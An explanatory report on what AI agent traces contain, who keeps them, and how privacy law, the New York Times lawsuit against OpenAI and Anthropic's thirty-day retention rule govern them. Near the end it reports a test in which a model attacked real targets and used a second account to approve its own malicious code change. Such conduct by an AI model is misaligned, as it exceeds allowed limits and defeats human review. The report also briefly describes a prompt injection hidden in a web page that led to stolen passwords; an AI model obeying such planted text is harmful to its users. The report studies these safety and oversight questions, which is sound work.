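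The post suggests two fixes for monitors that fail silently. The first is to log flags separately from the switch that turns off blocking, so that a tester who turns off blocking doesn't also turn off logging. The second is to regularly send the system a known bad input and check that it sets off the alarm. Neither fix requires anyone to read more customer data, and a daily test message on the contractor platforms would probably have exposed the missing filters in May 2025.

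## What do an agent's records contain, and who is exposed by keeping them?

An agent's records hold far more than a chat's. A chat record contains what the user typed, pasted or uploaded and what the model answered. People tell chatbots very private things, but they generally know what they have told them. An agent collects most of its material itself. The user types a sentence, and the agent opens the files, mailboxes and web pages that seem relevant. Their contents go into the prompt, which is sent to the provider, so the record can include pages of text that the user has never read.

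The records also contain the agent's own writing. Browser Use, a program that lets a model operate a web browser, saves a step-by-step record, or trace, of every session. For each step, the trace holds the page's address, the result of each action and the model's output, including its reasoning and the notes it keeps for later steps. *AgentTell* (2026), a study of how browser agents leak secrets, used those notes to check whether an agent had written a secret down before it reached a test page.

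### One trace, item by item

Suppose the fix for the password bug is live by Wednesday, and the engineer asks her agent to check whether it worked for the customers who complained. The agent can read the company's code, the shared support mailbox and the customer database, and it can use a browser. The details below are invented, but every step uses an ordinary tool.

| What happens | What goes into the record | Whose information it is |
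|---|---|---|
| The program builds the prompt | Her request, her name (in the folder path), the standing instructions and the saved notes | The engineer's and her employer's |
| The agent searches the support mailbox | Forty complaints with names and addresses. One woman writes that she changed her password because her ex-husband was reading her messages | The customers' and the ex-husband's |
| It opens a settings file to find the database | The database password and a key for a payment company's service | The employer's and the payment company's |
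| It queries the database | Phone numbers and login times for the forty customers | The customers' |
| It takes a screenshot of the support desk | An open ticket, and a pop-up in which a colleague says he will be in hospital on Friday | A customer's and the colleague's |
| It rereads the code of the fix | Source code | The employer's |
| It saves a note for next time | "Older phones still fail. Ask Tom, who wrote the login page" | The employer's and Tom's |

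More than forty people appear in this trace, and probably only the engineer knows that their details have gone to an AI company. She did not choose most of those details. She asked about a bug, and a search of the mailbox returned information about a stranger's marriage.

Passwords and payment keys pose a more immediate risk than details like phone numbers, which stay mildly private for years. Anyone who finds a working key can use it to harm its owner right away, as the campaigns run on stolen keys show. Keys get into records partly because agents work with whatever access their users have. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) examines skills, which are add-on packages of instructions and scripts for agents. The scripts can reach passwords and keys already stored on the user's machine, and a developer may also log a key by mistake.

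Because the software resends the history with every request, each item appears many times. If the agent reads the settings file in the twelfth of sixty rounds, the database password goes out with each of the next 48 requests, unless the software shortens the history first. A provider that removes the password from one stored request still has it in the others.

Copies can also end up with companies that neither the engineer nor the provider thought about. Researchers at the Rochester Institute of Technology tested how agents handle Social Security numbers, which an agent may well come across while reading someone's email. According to RIT's *New privacy tool helps detect when AI agents become double agents*, agents running on Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek models did not refuse to handle the numbers through third-party tools, while those running on GPT-4o consistently refused. Newer models have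 since replaced GPT-4o, so the differences between models matter less than the fact that data can reach outside tools, each of which may keep its own log of what it received.

Few studies have counted what real traces contain. Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, found 182 credentials and 367 items of personal data in 315,320 blocks of model reasoning from session logs that developers had put online. Developers who publish a log have usually decided that it is harmless, so private logs probably contain more of both.

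### The employer's copy

The provider's record is one of several. Companies increasingly keep traces of their own agents, and these can be better for an investigation than the provider's.

Suppose one of the forty customers complains next week that a stranger's phone number turned up in an email from the company. To explain it, an investigator has to connect the person who gave the task, the agent that carried it out, the prompt, the text the agent retrieved, the tool call that sent the email, and the result. Without the prompt, the investigator can't tell whether the engineer asked for the email, and without the retrieved text, they can't rule out a planted instruction. If the trace doesn't identify the person, the investigator has no one to ask. Many companies have all six, but in separate systems that don't share an identifier, and matching them up afterwards by time of day is slow and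 unreliable.

Commercial products can link an agent's records to the person who used it. Microsoft's security product Defender collects traces that can include a session's full inputs and outputs, together with the ID of the employee who ran it. It keeps these traces for up to 30 days. Its inventory of agents, and data it shares with Microsoft's broader investigation tool, Defender XDR, can be kept for up to 180 days. The customer and its developers decide how much content the traces include, so two companies using the same product may hold very different records.

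These traces expose the engineer to her employer much more than the provider's copy exposes her to the provider, because her manager knows her and she is only one of the provider's millions of users. A trace with her ID on it shows when she worked, what she had to ask and how closely she checked the results. Anthropic used its Claude Code records to work out how often groups of users let the agent act without approvals and how often they interrupted it, and an employer could do the same for one person. If she uses the work agent over lunch to draft a letter to her doctor, the trace includes that too.

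Some of the software is meant for watching staff. RAND's *Recording Agent and Model Activity, Tool Invocation, and Prompt Chains*, a page in a security guide, points readers to more than a dozen monitoring products. One is Microsoft's Purview Insider Risk Management, which employers use to look for staff who may be leaking or stealing data. A company may have good reasons to run it. A zero data retention contract with the model's provider doesn't protect the engineer here, because it doesn't cover what her employer stores.

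### Full, redacted or metadata only

The provider and the employer could both keep less by redacting the log (blanking out names, addresses and numbers) or by storing only metadata, such as times, tool names, row counts and error messages.

In *Where the Evidence Lives*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how each choice affects fault repair and customer privacy. They built three small data-processing workflows with invented customers and planted faults, such as output containing the wrong customer's records. They exported the traces of 240 runs in fifteen versions and gave each version to a program that tried to repair the fault. They also tried to identify the customer from the same trace. Five of the versions show the pattern.

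| Version of the trace | Faulty runs with correct output afterwards (of 210) | Runs in which the customer's email or account number was still recoverable (of 240) |
|---|---|---|
| Full content | 210 | 240 |
| Redacted by pattern matching | 140 | 163 |
| Metadata only | 115 | 0 |
| Content replaced by comparisons | 210 | 0 |
| Content with consistent pseudonyms | 210 | 0 |

Sixty of the faults involved another customer's records. The program found all sixty in the full-content traces and none in the redacted or metadata-only traces. It has to compare two names to detect that records belong to the wrong person, and redaction had blanked out both.

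The redacted traces also protected people poorly. The pattern matching missed addresses that the software had encoded in notifications, and an attacker with a list of 32 candidates could identify the right customer in 225 of the 240 runs. *CatchBench* (2026), a collection of public agent traces, reports that a scan of its cleaned traces for seven kinds of personal data found none, but warns that this is "not a guarantee that no indirect identifier survives".

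The two versions at the bottom of the table did much better. In one, the software that exports the trace compares identities itself and records only the result, for example that none of the records belong to the requested customer. In the other, the software replaces each identity with a pseudonym that stays the same throughout the run. A second repair program, written independently, fixed all 42 faults with the pseudonyms and 39 with the comparisons.

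The zeros in the table make these versions look somewhat safer than they are, because Xu and colleagues wrote the pseudonym software for the same kinds of identifier that their attack searched for. In one workflow, pseudonyms also made it easier to tell that two traces concerned the same customer. An attacker who knew how many rows each customer had in the database could pick out the right customer in 97 of 240 runs from any version, including the metadata, which contained the row counts. Removing the counts from the comparison version stopped this attack without spoiling any repairs.

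Metadata can reveal a good deal in other ways too. *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (2025) tested whether an observer who sees only which sites an agent visits could reconstruct the user's question or infer personal traits. In two of its sets of test questions, the agent visited an average of 70 to 78 sites per question, which gives the observer many visits to draw inferences from.

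Xu and colleagues tested faults, but someone investigating misuse would lose different information when logs are redacted or reduced to metadata. Metadata would probably be enough to expose the click farm, since a week of clicks on the same few pages stands out without any text. It would do little to expose the rocket developers in Yemen, whose sessions would look like anyone else's programming. In the Copilot demonstration, metadata could show that a preview page had contacted an unknown server, and when, but not that the attack started with a line hidden in a biography of Einstein. A redacted log might well keep that line, which contains nothing that looks like personal data, but it would hide the stolen passwords, and the victim needs to know which ones to change. A better log would replace each password with the name of the account it opens.

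### How records get out

Staff can read an agent's records, and companies often keep them for that purpose. Anthropic's staff, for example, read 92 of the contractors' conversations after the gap in its biological filters. Companies limit the risk by restricting access and logging who reads the records, but those measures depend on someone checking the log.

Records also leak. In January 2025, the security firm Wiz found that anyone on the internet could open a database belonging to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. It contained more than a million lines of logs, including users' chats and secret keys. Customers can also expose their own data. An ordinary company that buys cheap model access from an unknown reseller hands over its prompts, just as the attackers' agents did when they used Amazon's decoy servers.

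Anthropic publishes a report every half-year on government requests for content, for records other than content, and for emergency disclosure (Anthropic, 2026). In October 2025, Forbes reported that US investigators had obtained a warrant for OpenAI's data on a ChatGPT user, who had mentioned his prompts to an undercover agent. A provider can hand over only what it has, so a company that keeps prompts for thirty days can give a government far more than one that keeps none.

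### The New York Times and the deleted chats

The largest disclosure so far came through a copyright lawsuit that did not involve the users. In December 2023, the New York Times sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft, alleging that they had copied millions of its articles to train their models. Other publishers later joined the case. The publishers wanted ChatGPT's logs to see how often it reproduced their articles, and discovered that OpenAI was still deleting some of the logs.

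On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". OpenAI normally removed a chat from its systems within 30 days after the user deleted it. Under the order, a deleted chat still disappeared from the user's screen, but OpenAI kept it.

According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order to preserve data covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, as well as customers who used the API, through which many companies run their agents. It exempted ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu. API customers with zero data retention were unaffected because OpenAI had none of their data to preserve.

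The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), issued in October, ended OpenAI's duty to keep new data as of 26 September 2025. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except data from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. It also agreed to keep preserving the logs of accounts linked to about 90 web domains, most of them news sites, wherever the users were. That October, OpenAI said that the remaining data was limited, that it dated from April to September 2025, and that only a small legal and security team could open it.

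The publishers and OpenAI separately disputed whether the publishers could read any logs. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* claims that the publishers first demanded 1.4 billion conversations. According to National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026), they asked for 120 million and then accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reports that OpenAI chose these at random from conversations between December 2022 and November 2024, leaving out business, education and API customers.

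In October 2025, OpenAI changed its position and proposed to search the sample and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. Wang rejected the proposal and on 7 November ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million conversations, with identifying details removed. She declined to reconsider in December, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her order on 5 January 2026.

Wang reasoned that conversations without any of the publishers' text were still relevant, because they could show whether ChatGPT's answers compete with newspapers. Stein accepted that users had "sincere" privacy interests but thought it was sufficient to reduce the sample, remove identifying details, and restrict the use of the evidence with a protective order. OpenAI had cited a case about wiretapped phone calls, but Stein found that ChatGPT's users were different because they had "voluntarily submitted"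 their messages.

That last argument fits a chat better than an agent's trace. The engineer voluntarily submitted her sentence, and perhaps the company's mailbox, but the woman who mentioned her ex-husband was writing to an app company to complain about being logged out. A court might say she took that risk by writing to the company, but the question did not come up here because the sample contained only consumer chats.

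OpenAI delivered the sample on 15 December 2025, after an AI tool had made more than 19 billion redactions, which the judge estimated at over a thousand per conversation. Wang called the data "unusable", according to the publishers' later motion for sanctions (News Plaintiffs, 2026). OpenAI began supplying a version with fewer redactions on 22 January. Redacted traces caused similar problems for Xu and colleagues' program.

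In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more conversations, which *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) describes as recently discovered and anonymous. *OpenAI оказалась под угрозой жёстких санкций из-за сокрытия улик* (Darth Sahara, 2026) reports the publishers' claim that OpenAI had two anonymised collections of about 10 million and 78 million chats, and had searched them while building a system to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected text. The two collections add up to 88 million, so the conversations Wang ordered probably came from this product work. If they are the same chats, engineers used messages that people wrote for their own reasons as test material, and those messages later became evidence for newspapers.

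In their July 2026 motion for sanctions, the publishers accused OpenAI of deleting billions of conversations, some after the May 2025 preservation order, and of hiding its ability to search them. AsiaOne's *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026) quotes a company spokesman who called the allegations "blatantly false" and accused the Times of invading the privacy of people unconnected with the case. *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* (Moreno, 2026) reports that OpenAI told the court in August that it had not violated the order. OpenAI also had commercial reasons to withhold the logs, but those reasons do not make its privacy argument wrong.

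OpenAI's expert found 24 word-for-word reproductions in the 20 million conversations, or about one in 830,000, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). The publishers say deletions skewed the sample, which they wanted for more than finding exact copies. Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026) reports that the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on the main copyright question in early November.

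### When the log protects the people in it

Deleting everything immediately would have spared ChatGPT's users this, but it would also leave people worse off when an agent mishandles their data. If the engineer's agent sends one customer's phone number to another, the company needs a record to find out whose number it was, who received it and whether the same thing happened to anyone else. Without a record, the company wouldn't know which customers to warn.

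Anthropic's incidents support the same conclusion. The victims it contacted about the break-ins disclosed in July learned of them only because Anthropic still had the transcripts. But it can't confirm what another of its agents meant to delete, because that agent wasn't logged.

This argument is stronger for some records than for others. Xu and colleagues' comparisons revealed every wrong-customer fault without using any customer's name, so a company can trace many accidents from records that hold much less than the full content. For accidents, the employer's own log is usually the better place to look, since the employer knows who its customers are and how to reach them. The provider's copy matters more when the employer is careless or is itself doing harm.

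The ex-husband benefits least from these records. If the trace leaked, a careful investigation could establish that a claim about him had got out, but the company couldn't notify him because all it has is a sentence about him in someone else's email.

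## What does the law require to be kept, and what to be deleted?

Suppose one of the forty customers lives in France and asks the app company to delete everything it holds about her. Her complaint is in the support mailbox, in the trace of the engineer's agent and in the provider's records. The company has to delete all of it unless it has a legal reason to keep some, and several laws require companies to keep records of what their systems did.

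The conflict between rules to delete data and rules to keep it is sharpest in the European Union. Its general data protection law, the GDPR, limits how long a company can keep information about people, while its AI Act sets a minimum period for keeping some logs. The United States has no general federal privacy law, so limits there come mostly from sector rules, contracts and courts.

### The AI Act's six months

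The AI Act's logging rules cover only systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The main examples in Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a note by lawyers, are systems for sensitive decisions about people, such as recruiting and managing staff or judging whether someone can repay a loan, and regulated products with AI in them, such as medical devices and lifts. An ordinary coding agent belongs to neither group.

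Under the European Commission's *Article 12*, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life, so that people can trace what it did and spot risks. Article 19, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires the system's maker to keep the logs it controls for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the same of organisations that use the system, for the logs they control. Financial institutions keep these logs with the records that financial law already requires.

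Both six-month rules apply only where other law, "in particular" data protection law, doesn't provide otherwise, so a company can't treat them as permission to store whatever an agent has read. Article 12 doesn't require full text either. It lists specific contents only for systems that identify people at a distance by face or other physical traits, whose logs must include the input that led to a match. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls fall short where people and AI share high-risk work, because many failures come from confusion over who was meant to check what. If regulators adopted this scholarly view of what the Article should require, companies would have to record more about the staff who work with an agent.

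None of these duties is in force yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them a few days before they were due to start on 2 August 2026. They now start on 2 December 2027 for sensitive decisions about people and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Omnibus left Articles 12, 19 and 26 unchanged. A system on the market before its date has to comply only if its maker significantly changes the design afterwards, but systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A bank that launches a credit-scoring agent in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design could therefore avoid the logging duty indefinitely.

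The Act calls the maker of a system its "provider", which may not be the company that runs the model. If a bank builds a credit-scoring agent on Claude and puts it into service under its own name, the bank is the provider and has to keep the logs. Anthropic is then a supplier and must agree with the bank in writing on what information and technical access the bank will get. As a supplier, a model company therefore has no reason of its own under these rules to store prompts for thirty days.

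Two newer provisions come closer to doing so. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A company can break the ban with a general-purpose system if people can foreseeably and repeatedly get such output from it and the safeguards are inadequate. The preamble lists abuse detection as a possible safeguard, provided it complies with data protection law. But it gives no retention period, and a preamble only helps courts interpret a law; it doesn't create duties.

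The other provision lets the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for the Act, order a company to retain all data and documents that the Office considers necessary for checking compliance. With some exceptions, this power covers systems whose maker also built the underlying model, which seems to include Claude Code and Codex. Such an order could work much like the one in the New York Times case, which required OpenAI to keep chats that its users had deleted.

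### Other reasons to keep

Article 32 of the GDPR requires companies to protect personal data with security appropriate to the risk. It doesn't mention logs, but a company without any would struggle to comply with Article 33, which requires it to tell the regulator about a breach within 72 hours of learning of it and, where possible, to give the approximate number of people affected. The law doesn't specify how much to log, so the company has to decide. Xu and colleagues tested comparisons that found every wrong-customer fault without naming a customer, which suggests that much security logging can be done without recording the full content.

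Financial rules set fixed retention periods, but only for particular kinds of record. EU investment firms must keep communications about client orders for five years, or seven if the regulator asks. US securities brokers must keep communications about their business for three years. If an agent writes to a client about an order, the firm must keep the message. It is less clear whether the firm must also keep the prompts that produced it. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) and the detailed rules under it have required financial firms to log events in their computer systems and decide how long to keep the logs.

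Zero data retention has an exception because of US law on child abuse. Online services that learn of apparent child sexual abuse material must report it to a national clearinghouse, and since 2024 they have had to preserve the contents of each report for a year. The law does not require them to search for such material. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the company keeps images flagged as possible abuse material for manual review and reporting, even for customers with zero data retention. The exception, as OpenAI describes it, covers only the flagged images.

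The GDPR lets a company process personal data to meet a legal obligation only if that obligation comes from EU or member state law. If US law requires a provider to keep a flagged image from a user in France, the provider therefore needs another ground under the GDPR, most likely the legitimate-interest test described below.

### Duties to delete

The GDPR sets no fixed retention period. It requires a company to collect personal data for stated purposes and not reuse it in incompatible ways (purpose limitation), to process no more than is necessary for those purposes (minimisation), and to keep it in identifiable form no longer than necessary (storage limitation). The forty customers wrote to the app company to get their logins fixed. Checking the fix is well within that purpose, but the engineer's agent read entire complaints when it probably needed only a list of accounts. A provider that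 searches the same text for signs of hacking is using it for a purpose the customers never had in mind.

People can also ask a company to erase their data, and the company normally has a month to respond. If the provider keeps a record for only thirty days, it will usually have deleted the text by the time its response is due.

Flagged records may be kept longer. Anthropic's listing for Claude in Slack's app directory gives a retention period of up to two years for inputs and outputs if its classifiers flag a prompt as a violation, and up to seven years for the classifiers' scores. Most flags are probably false alarms, so unless someone reviews them and deletes the text of the false ones, many of the records kept longest could belong to people who did nothing wrong. Keeping those records would be hard to defend as necessary.

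Some professions have stricter rules. The US health privacy law, HIPAA, lets a hospital share patient records with a vendor only under a contract that gives the vendor its own duties, and it limits most uses of the records to the minimum necessary. It doesn't forbid the vendor from storing the records for thirty days. HIPAA also requires hospitals to log activity in systems that hold patient records.

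Legal privilege protects confidential communications between lawyer and client from disclosure in court. In the United States, a client can lose the privilege by sharing those communications with outsiders, though lawyers have long used outside email and storage companies without losing it. If a provider's staff may open a stored prompt after it is flagged, an opponent can argue that privilege was lost, but that access doesn't settle the question. In a 2024 opinion that doesn't bind courts, the American Bar Association advised lawyers to get a client's informed consent before putting confidential information into AI tools that learn from what users enter.

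Bank secrecy varies by country. Austria and Luxembourg have it in statute, while in Germany it follows from the contract between bank and customer.

For many business customers, the most immediate limit on retention is a promise to a client. If a software firm has promised that no third party will store its client's source code, it breaks that promise when a provider keeps a prompt containing the code, even if the code contains no personal data and no privacy law applies. People often confuse this duty with data protection. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* attributes the reluctance of banks, healthcare providers and law firms to the idea that storing proprietary data violates the GDPR. The GDPR protects information about people, so it doesn't cover a trade secret that contains none. *If You Work in Law, Healthcare, or Finance, Read This* (Lutkus,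 2026) warns users in the same professions. The warning is sensible as advice to check their obligations, but it doesn't mean the retention is unlawful.

### Whose record is it?

Under the GDPR, a controller decides why and how to process personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. When the engineer's agent sends complaints to the provider to get an answer, the app company is the controller and the provider is its processor. The company is accountable to its customers, and the provider may use the data only as the company instructs.

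Anthropic's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025), in effect from February 2025, follows this pattern. Anthropic agrees to process customers' personal data only to provide or maintain its services and on the customer's documented instructions, unless the law requires otherwise. Misuse monitoring fits these terms poorly because it exists partly to protect other people from Anthropic's customers, and a customer running an extortion campaign is very unlikely to have instructed Anthropic to monitor him. For its most capable models, Anthropic also decides how long prompts are kept and who may read them.

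Under Article 28 of the GDPR, a processor that itself determines the purposes and means of processing counts as a controller for that processing, whatever the contract calls it. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, treats how long to keep data as the controller's decision. A provider that sets its own thirty-day retention period for its own safety purposes therefore probably becomes the controller of that record, while remaining a processor when it answers requests. Article 28 is settled law, but its application to safety monitoring is a legal argument, though a strong one.

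Providers can argue instead that they monitor on the customer's behalf. OpenAI's *Data Processing Addendum* (2024) lists "platform abuse, trust and safety monitoring" among the things OpenAI does for the customer. Customers benefit when a monitor detects a thief using their key, and they have arguably asked for the monitoring by signing the contract. This argument is stronger when the monitor looks for stolen keys than when it looks for abuse by the customer.

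Two clauses in Anthropic's contract are hard to reconcile with Anthropic acting only as a processor. One lets Anthropic keep customer data after the contract ends where this is necessary to combat harmful use. Article 28 lets a processor keep data after that point only if EU or national law requires storage, so Anthropic would presumably have to hold the data as a controller. The other clause bars Anthropic from combining one customer's personal data with data it receives from others, except as data protection law permits. An investigator who connects three accounts because the same list of named targets appears in each is doing something very close to combining data in this way, and would need the exception.

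A provider that is a controller needs its own legal ground for keeping the record. It has to publish information about the monitoring for people like the woman who mentioned her ex-husband, and answer their requests itself instead of forwarding them to the customer, as Anthropic does under its contract. The app company needs its own legal ground for passing its customers' messages to a second controller. Sending the data to the United States is also more complicated, because the standard clauses in Anthropic's contract cover only transfers to processors.

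Removing names from a trace may not take it outside the GDPR. In July 2026, the EDPB published draft guidelines under which the same data can be anonymous for one company and personal for another. Mondaq's *Privacy Corner* (2026) points out an exception for processors, for whom data is personal whenever it is personal for the controller. If the app company could still recognise its customers in a redacted trace, the trace would be personal data in the provider's hands too, even if nobody there could identify anyone. The commentator finds this hard to follow, since an independent company could receive the same file without the GDPR applying. The EDPB was taking comments on the draft until the end of October.

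### Thirty days under the legitimate-interest test

A provider acting as controller would most likely rely on the GDPR's legitimate interest basis, which allows processing that is necessary for a legitimate interest of the company or of someone else, unless the interests and rights of the people in the data outweigh that interest. A good test case is the rule Anthropic introduced in June 2026 for its most capable models, described in *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*.

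Anthropic can easily show a legitimate interest. It wants to stop espionage and extortion, and the GDPR's preamble lists fraud prevention and network security as legitimate interests.

Necessity is harder to show, because the provider has to establish that less intrusive means would not work as well. Anthropic points to attacks spread over many requests, such as hundreds of slight variations of a prompt sent in case one works. A regulator could accept this and still ask why the record must include the full text of every customer's requests, and why it is kept for thirty days rather than fourteen. Catching the invented attacker who sent one weakly suspicious request a day would justify keeping it for about three weeks. According to Metz, in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, Anthropic began in late November to let business customers hold the thirty-day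 record themselves. If that catches misuse equally well, a copy on the provider's own servers is harder to justify.

The last step weighs the harm to the people in the record. Many of them have never dealt with an AI company and would not expect one to hold their messages. But Anthropic's staff can open a conversation only if it has been flagged for potential serious harm or the customer asks in writing. A small group of approved reviewers opens these conversations in software that blocks copying and export, and a log they can't alter records each access. Anthropic deletes the text after thirty days unless it is part of an investigation or the law requires the company to keep it. For most people, a record that nobody opens and that is soon deleted does little harm, so a regulator could reasonably accept the thirty-day period for ordinary personal data.

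Sensitive data is a bigger obstacle. Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing data that reveals matters such as health, religion or trade union membership unless a listed exception applies, and legitimate interest isn't one of them. In 2023 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that when a company collects mixed data in bulk and can't separate it at the time of collection, one sensitive item brings the whole set under the prohibition. An agent's traffic is this kind of mixture. Anthropic's contract lists "None" under the categories of sensitive data expected, but the app company can't control whether someone mentions an illness in a complaint.

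EU legislators removed a similar obstacle in July. The Omnibus lets companies process sensitive data where this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias in AI systems, which its preamble describes as a substantial public interest. It does not do the same for misuse monitoring. The European Commission has also proposed amending the GDPR in a separate package. In February, the EDPB and the EU institutions' data protection supervisor supported the aim of simplification but raised "key concerns", according to the EDPB's *115th Plenary meeting* (2026).

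### What regulators have said about agents

Data protection authorities began to publish on agents in late 2025, and most of what they have said concerns the companies that build and deploy them. The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), says that an organisation remains responsible for what happens to the data even when an agent acts autonomously. Its January report, summarised in Lewis Silkin's *ICO Tech Futures Report* (2026), warns that open-ended tasks can lead companies to define their purposes too broadly and give agents too much access. According to Egemenoglu's *Approaches Of Turkish And International Authorities To Agentic AI* (2026), the Turkish authority said in March that a company may have to keep reassessing its legal ground for processing data as an agent moves from step to step.

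Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, gave the most concrete advice in February. A&O Shearman's *AEPD Publishes Guidance On Agentic Artificial Intelligence From A Data Protection Perspective* (2026) describes its "Rule of 2", under which no system should combine all three of uncontrolled input, access to sensitive information and autonomous action. If the engineer's agent worked without approvals on Wednesday, it broke this rule, because it read mail that anyone could have sent and had access to the customer database. The AEPD also wants companies to document where an agent's data goes and which role each outside party plays, and to control the personal data in an agent's memory.

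Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises many of the large technology companies in the EU, has dealt with a problem close to misuse monitoring. Some companies had told people little about their AI because they feared that criminals who knew about a fraud detector would evade it. According to ITPro's *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*, the Commission replied that no explanation afterwards excuses a company from informing people beforehand. A provider could probably satisfy this by announcing that it reads requests together to look for misuse, without publishing the patterns it looks for. The Commission has also dealt with five companies about launching agents in the EU and found that it was still unclear how the agents use personal data.

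More detailed rules are on the way. Malcolm (2026), in *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers*, says the ICO will publish guidance on agents in spring 2027 and will act against firms that rush to market without considering privacy. In the same week in November, the Global Privacy Assembly, an international body of data protection authorities, adopted a resolution on agents.

### When the record is about staff

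Agent traces make it easy to monitor employees. European law allows some monitoring, but employers must tell employees about it and keep it proportionate. In 2017 the European Court of Human Rights ruled for a Romanian engineer whose employer had read his private messages, partly because the national courts had not checked whether he had been warned about the nature and extent of the monitoring. In December 2024 the French regulator, the CNIL, fined a property company €40,000 for excessive surveillance, including software that counted employees' inactive time and regularly took screenshots of their computers.

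Agent traces can hold both kinds of information, even when the employer collects them only to investigate security incidents. If a manager later searches the traces to find out which programmers ask the most basic questions, that is a new purpose under the principle of purpose limitation, and the employer has to justify it separately. Consent is a weak legal basis, since regulators doubt that an employee can freely refuse. In Germany, the works council, which represents the staff, has a say over any technical system capable of monitoring behaviour or performance, even if the employer doesn't intend to use it that way.

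If the employer uses AI to evaluate workers, the AI Act will also apply. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists employee monitoring and performance evaluation among the high-risk uses for which duties start in December 2027. From then, the employer will have to tell the affected workers and their representatives before using such a system, and keep the evaluating system's own logs for at least six months. US employers have more freedom to monitor their own systems, though New York, for instance, requires them to give new hires written notice of electronic monitoring.

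### One bank and its coding agent

Suppose a bank in Frankfurt uses a coding agent that runs on a US company's model. Some standing orders have gone out twice, and a programmer asks the agent to find out why. The agent reads the code, queries the live payments database and gets back 300 transfers with names, account numbers and payment references. One transfer went to a psychiatric clinic and another paid a trade union subscription. The agent sends all 300 to the US company, which keeps them for thirty days.

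| Rule | What it means for this trace | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act logging | Nothing, unless the bank also uses the agent to score borrowers or rate its programmers, and then only from December 2027 | The dates are law; the Commission has yet to adopt its final guidelines on what counts as high-risk |
| GDPR security and DORA | The bank must log enough to investigate incidents, and choose a retention period | Settled duty, but the amount is a matter of judgement |
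| Five years for client orders | Nothing, because these are payments and not investment orders | Settled |
| Money-laundering law | The bank must keep its payment records for at least five years, but in the payment system | Settled; a second copy in a trace adds nothing |
| GDPR minimisation | The agent should have worked on invented data or seen only the columns it needed | Settled |
| GDPR on sensitive data | The clinic and the union payments need an Article 9 exception | Settled for the bank; open for the provider's safety record |
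| Bank secrecy | The provider must be bound to confidentiality | Settled duty; whether thirty days of storage breaches it depends on the contracts |
| Transfer to the United States | The standard clauses cover the provider as processor | Open for any record it keeps as controller |
| German employment law | The works council has a say, since the trace shows how the programmer works | Settled |
| US child-abuse reporting | Nothing, because the trace contains no images | Settled |

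The agent also comes close to breaking the Spanish authority's Rule of 2, because strangers write the payment references, which makes the input uncontrolled, and the data is sensitive. To comply, the bank would have to make the programmer approve what the agent does. As Spanish guidance, the rule does not bind a German bank, but it takes little effort to follow. Giving the agent invented payments would deal with most of the rows in the table at once.

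Suppose that one of the 300 customers asks the bank, ten days later, to erase her data. Anti-money-laundering law requires the bank to keep the original payment record, so it has to refuse that part of her request. It should delete her transfer from the programmer's trace, unless it still needs the trace to explain the double payments. The provider will delete its copy on day thirty, about ten days before the bank has to answer her. But if a classifier has flagged the session, the provider may keep its copy for much longer, and the bank may not know that the copy exists.

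## Why did Anthropic require thirty days of records, and why did customers object?

Until June 2026, a bank could get a contract in which Anthropic promised to keep no copies of its prompts. Anthropic stopped offering this for its most capable models on 9 June, when it released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anyone using either model had to let the company keep every prompt and answer for at least thirty days.

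Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are the same underlying model. Mythos 5 goes only to approved partners, while Fable 5 is on general sale with extra filters that block or divert requests about hacking and dangerous biology. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's tests had found a big jump in hacking ability, and it delayed general release until the filters were ready. A later test by the UK AI Security Institute gives some idea of what the filters block. In late July, the institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times on several models, with safeguards off and internet access on. In ten runs, models took a total of 19 actions against real targets, and Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project and used a second account to approve its own change.

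### What the rule changed

Anthropic calls such models Covered Models and defines them as models whose abilities are a substantial step up from earlier ones and create elevated risk if people misuse them. The thirty-day rule applies on every platform that sells these models, including other companies' clouds, and will apply to future models of similar ability.

Most customers noticed no difference, because Anthropic already kept their prompts. The rule affected organisations with zero data retention (ZDR), as Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains.

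| Customer | What it had to do to use the new models |
|---|---|
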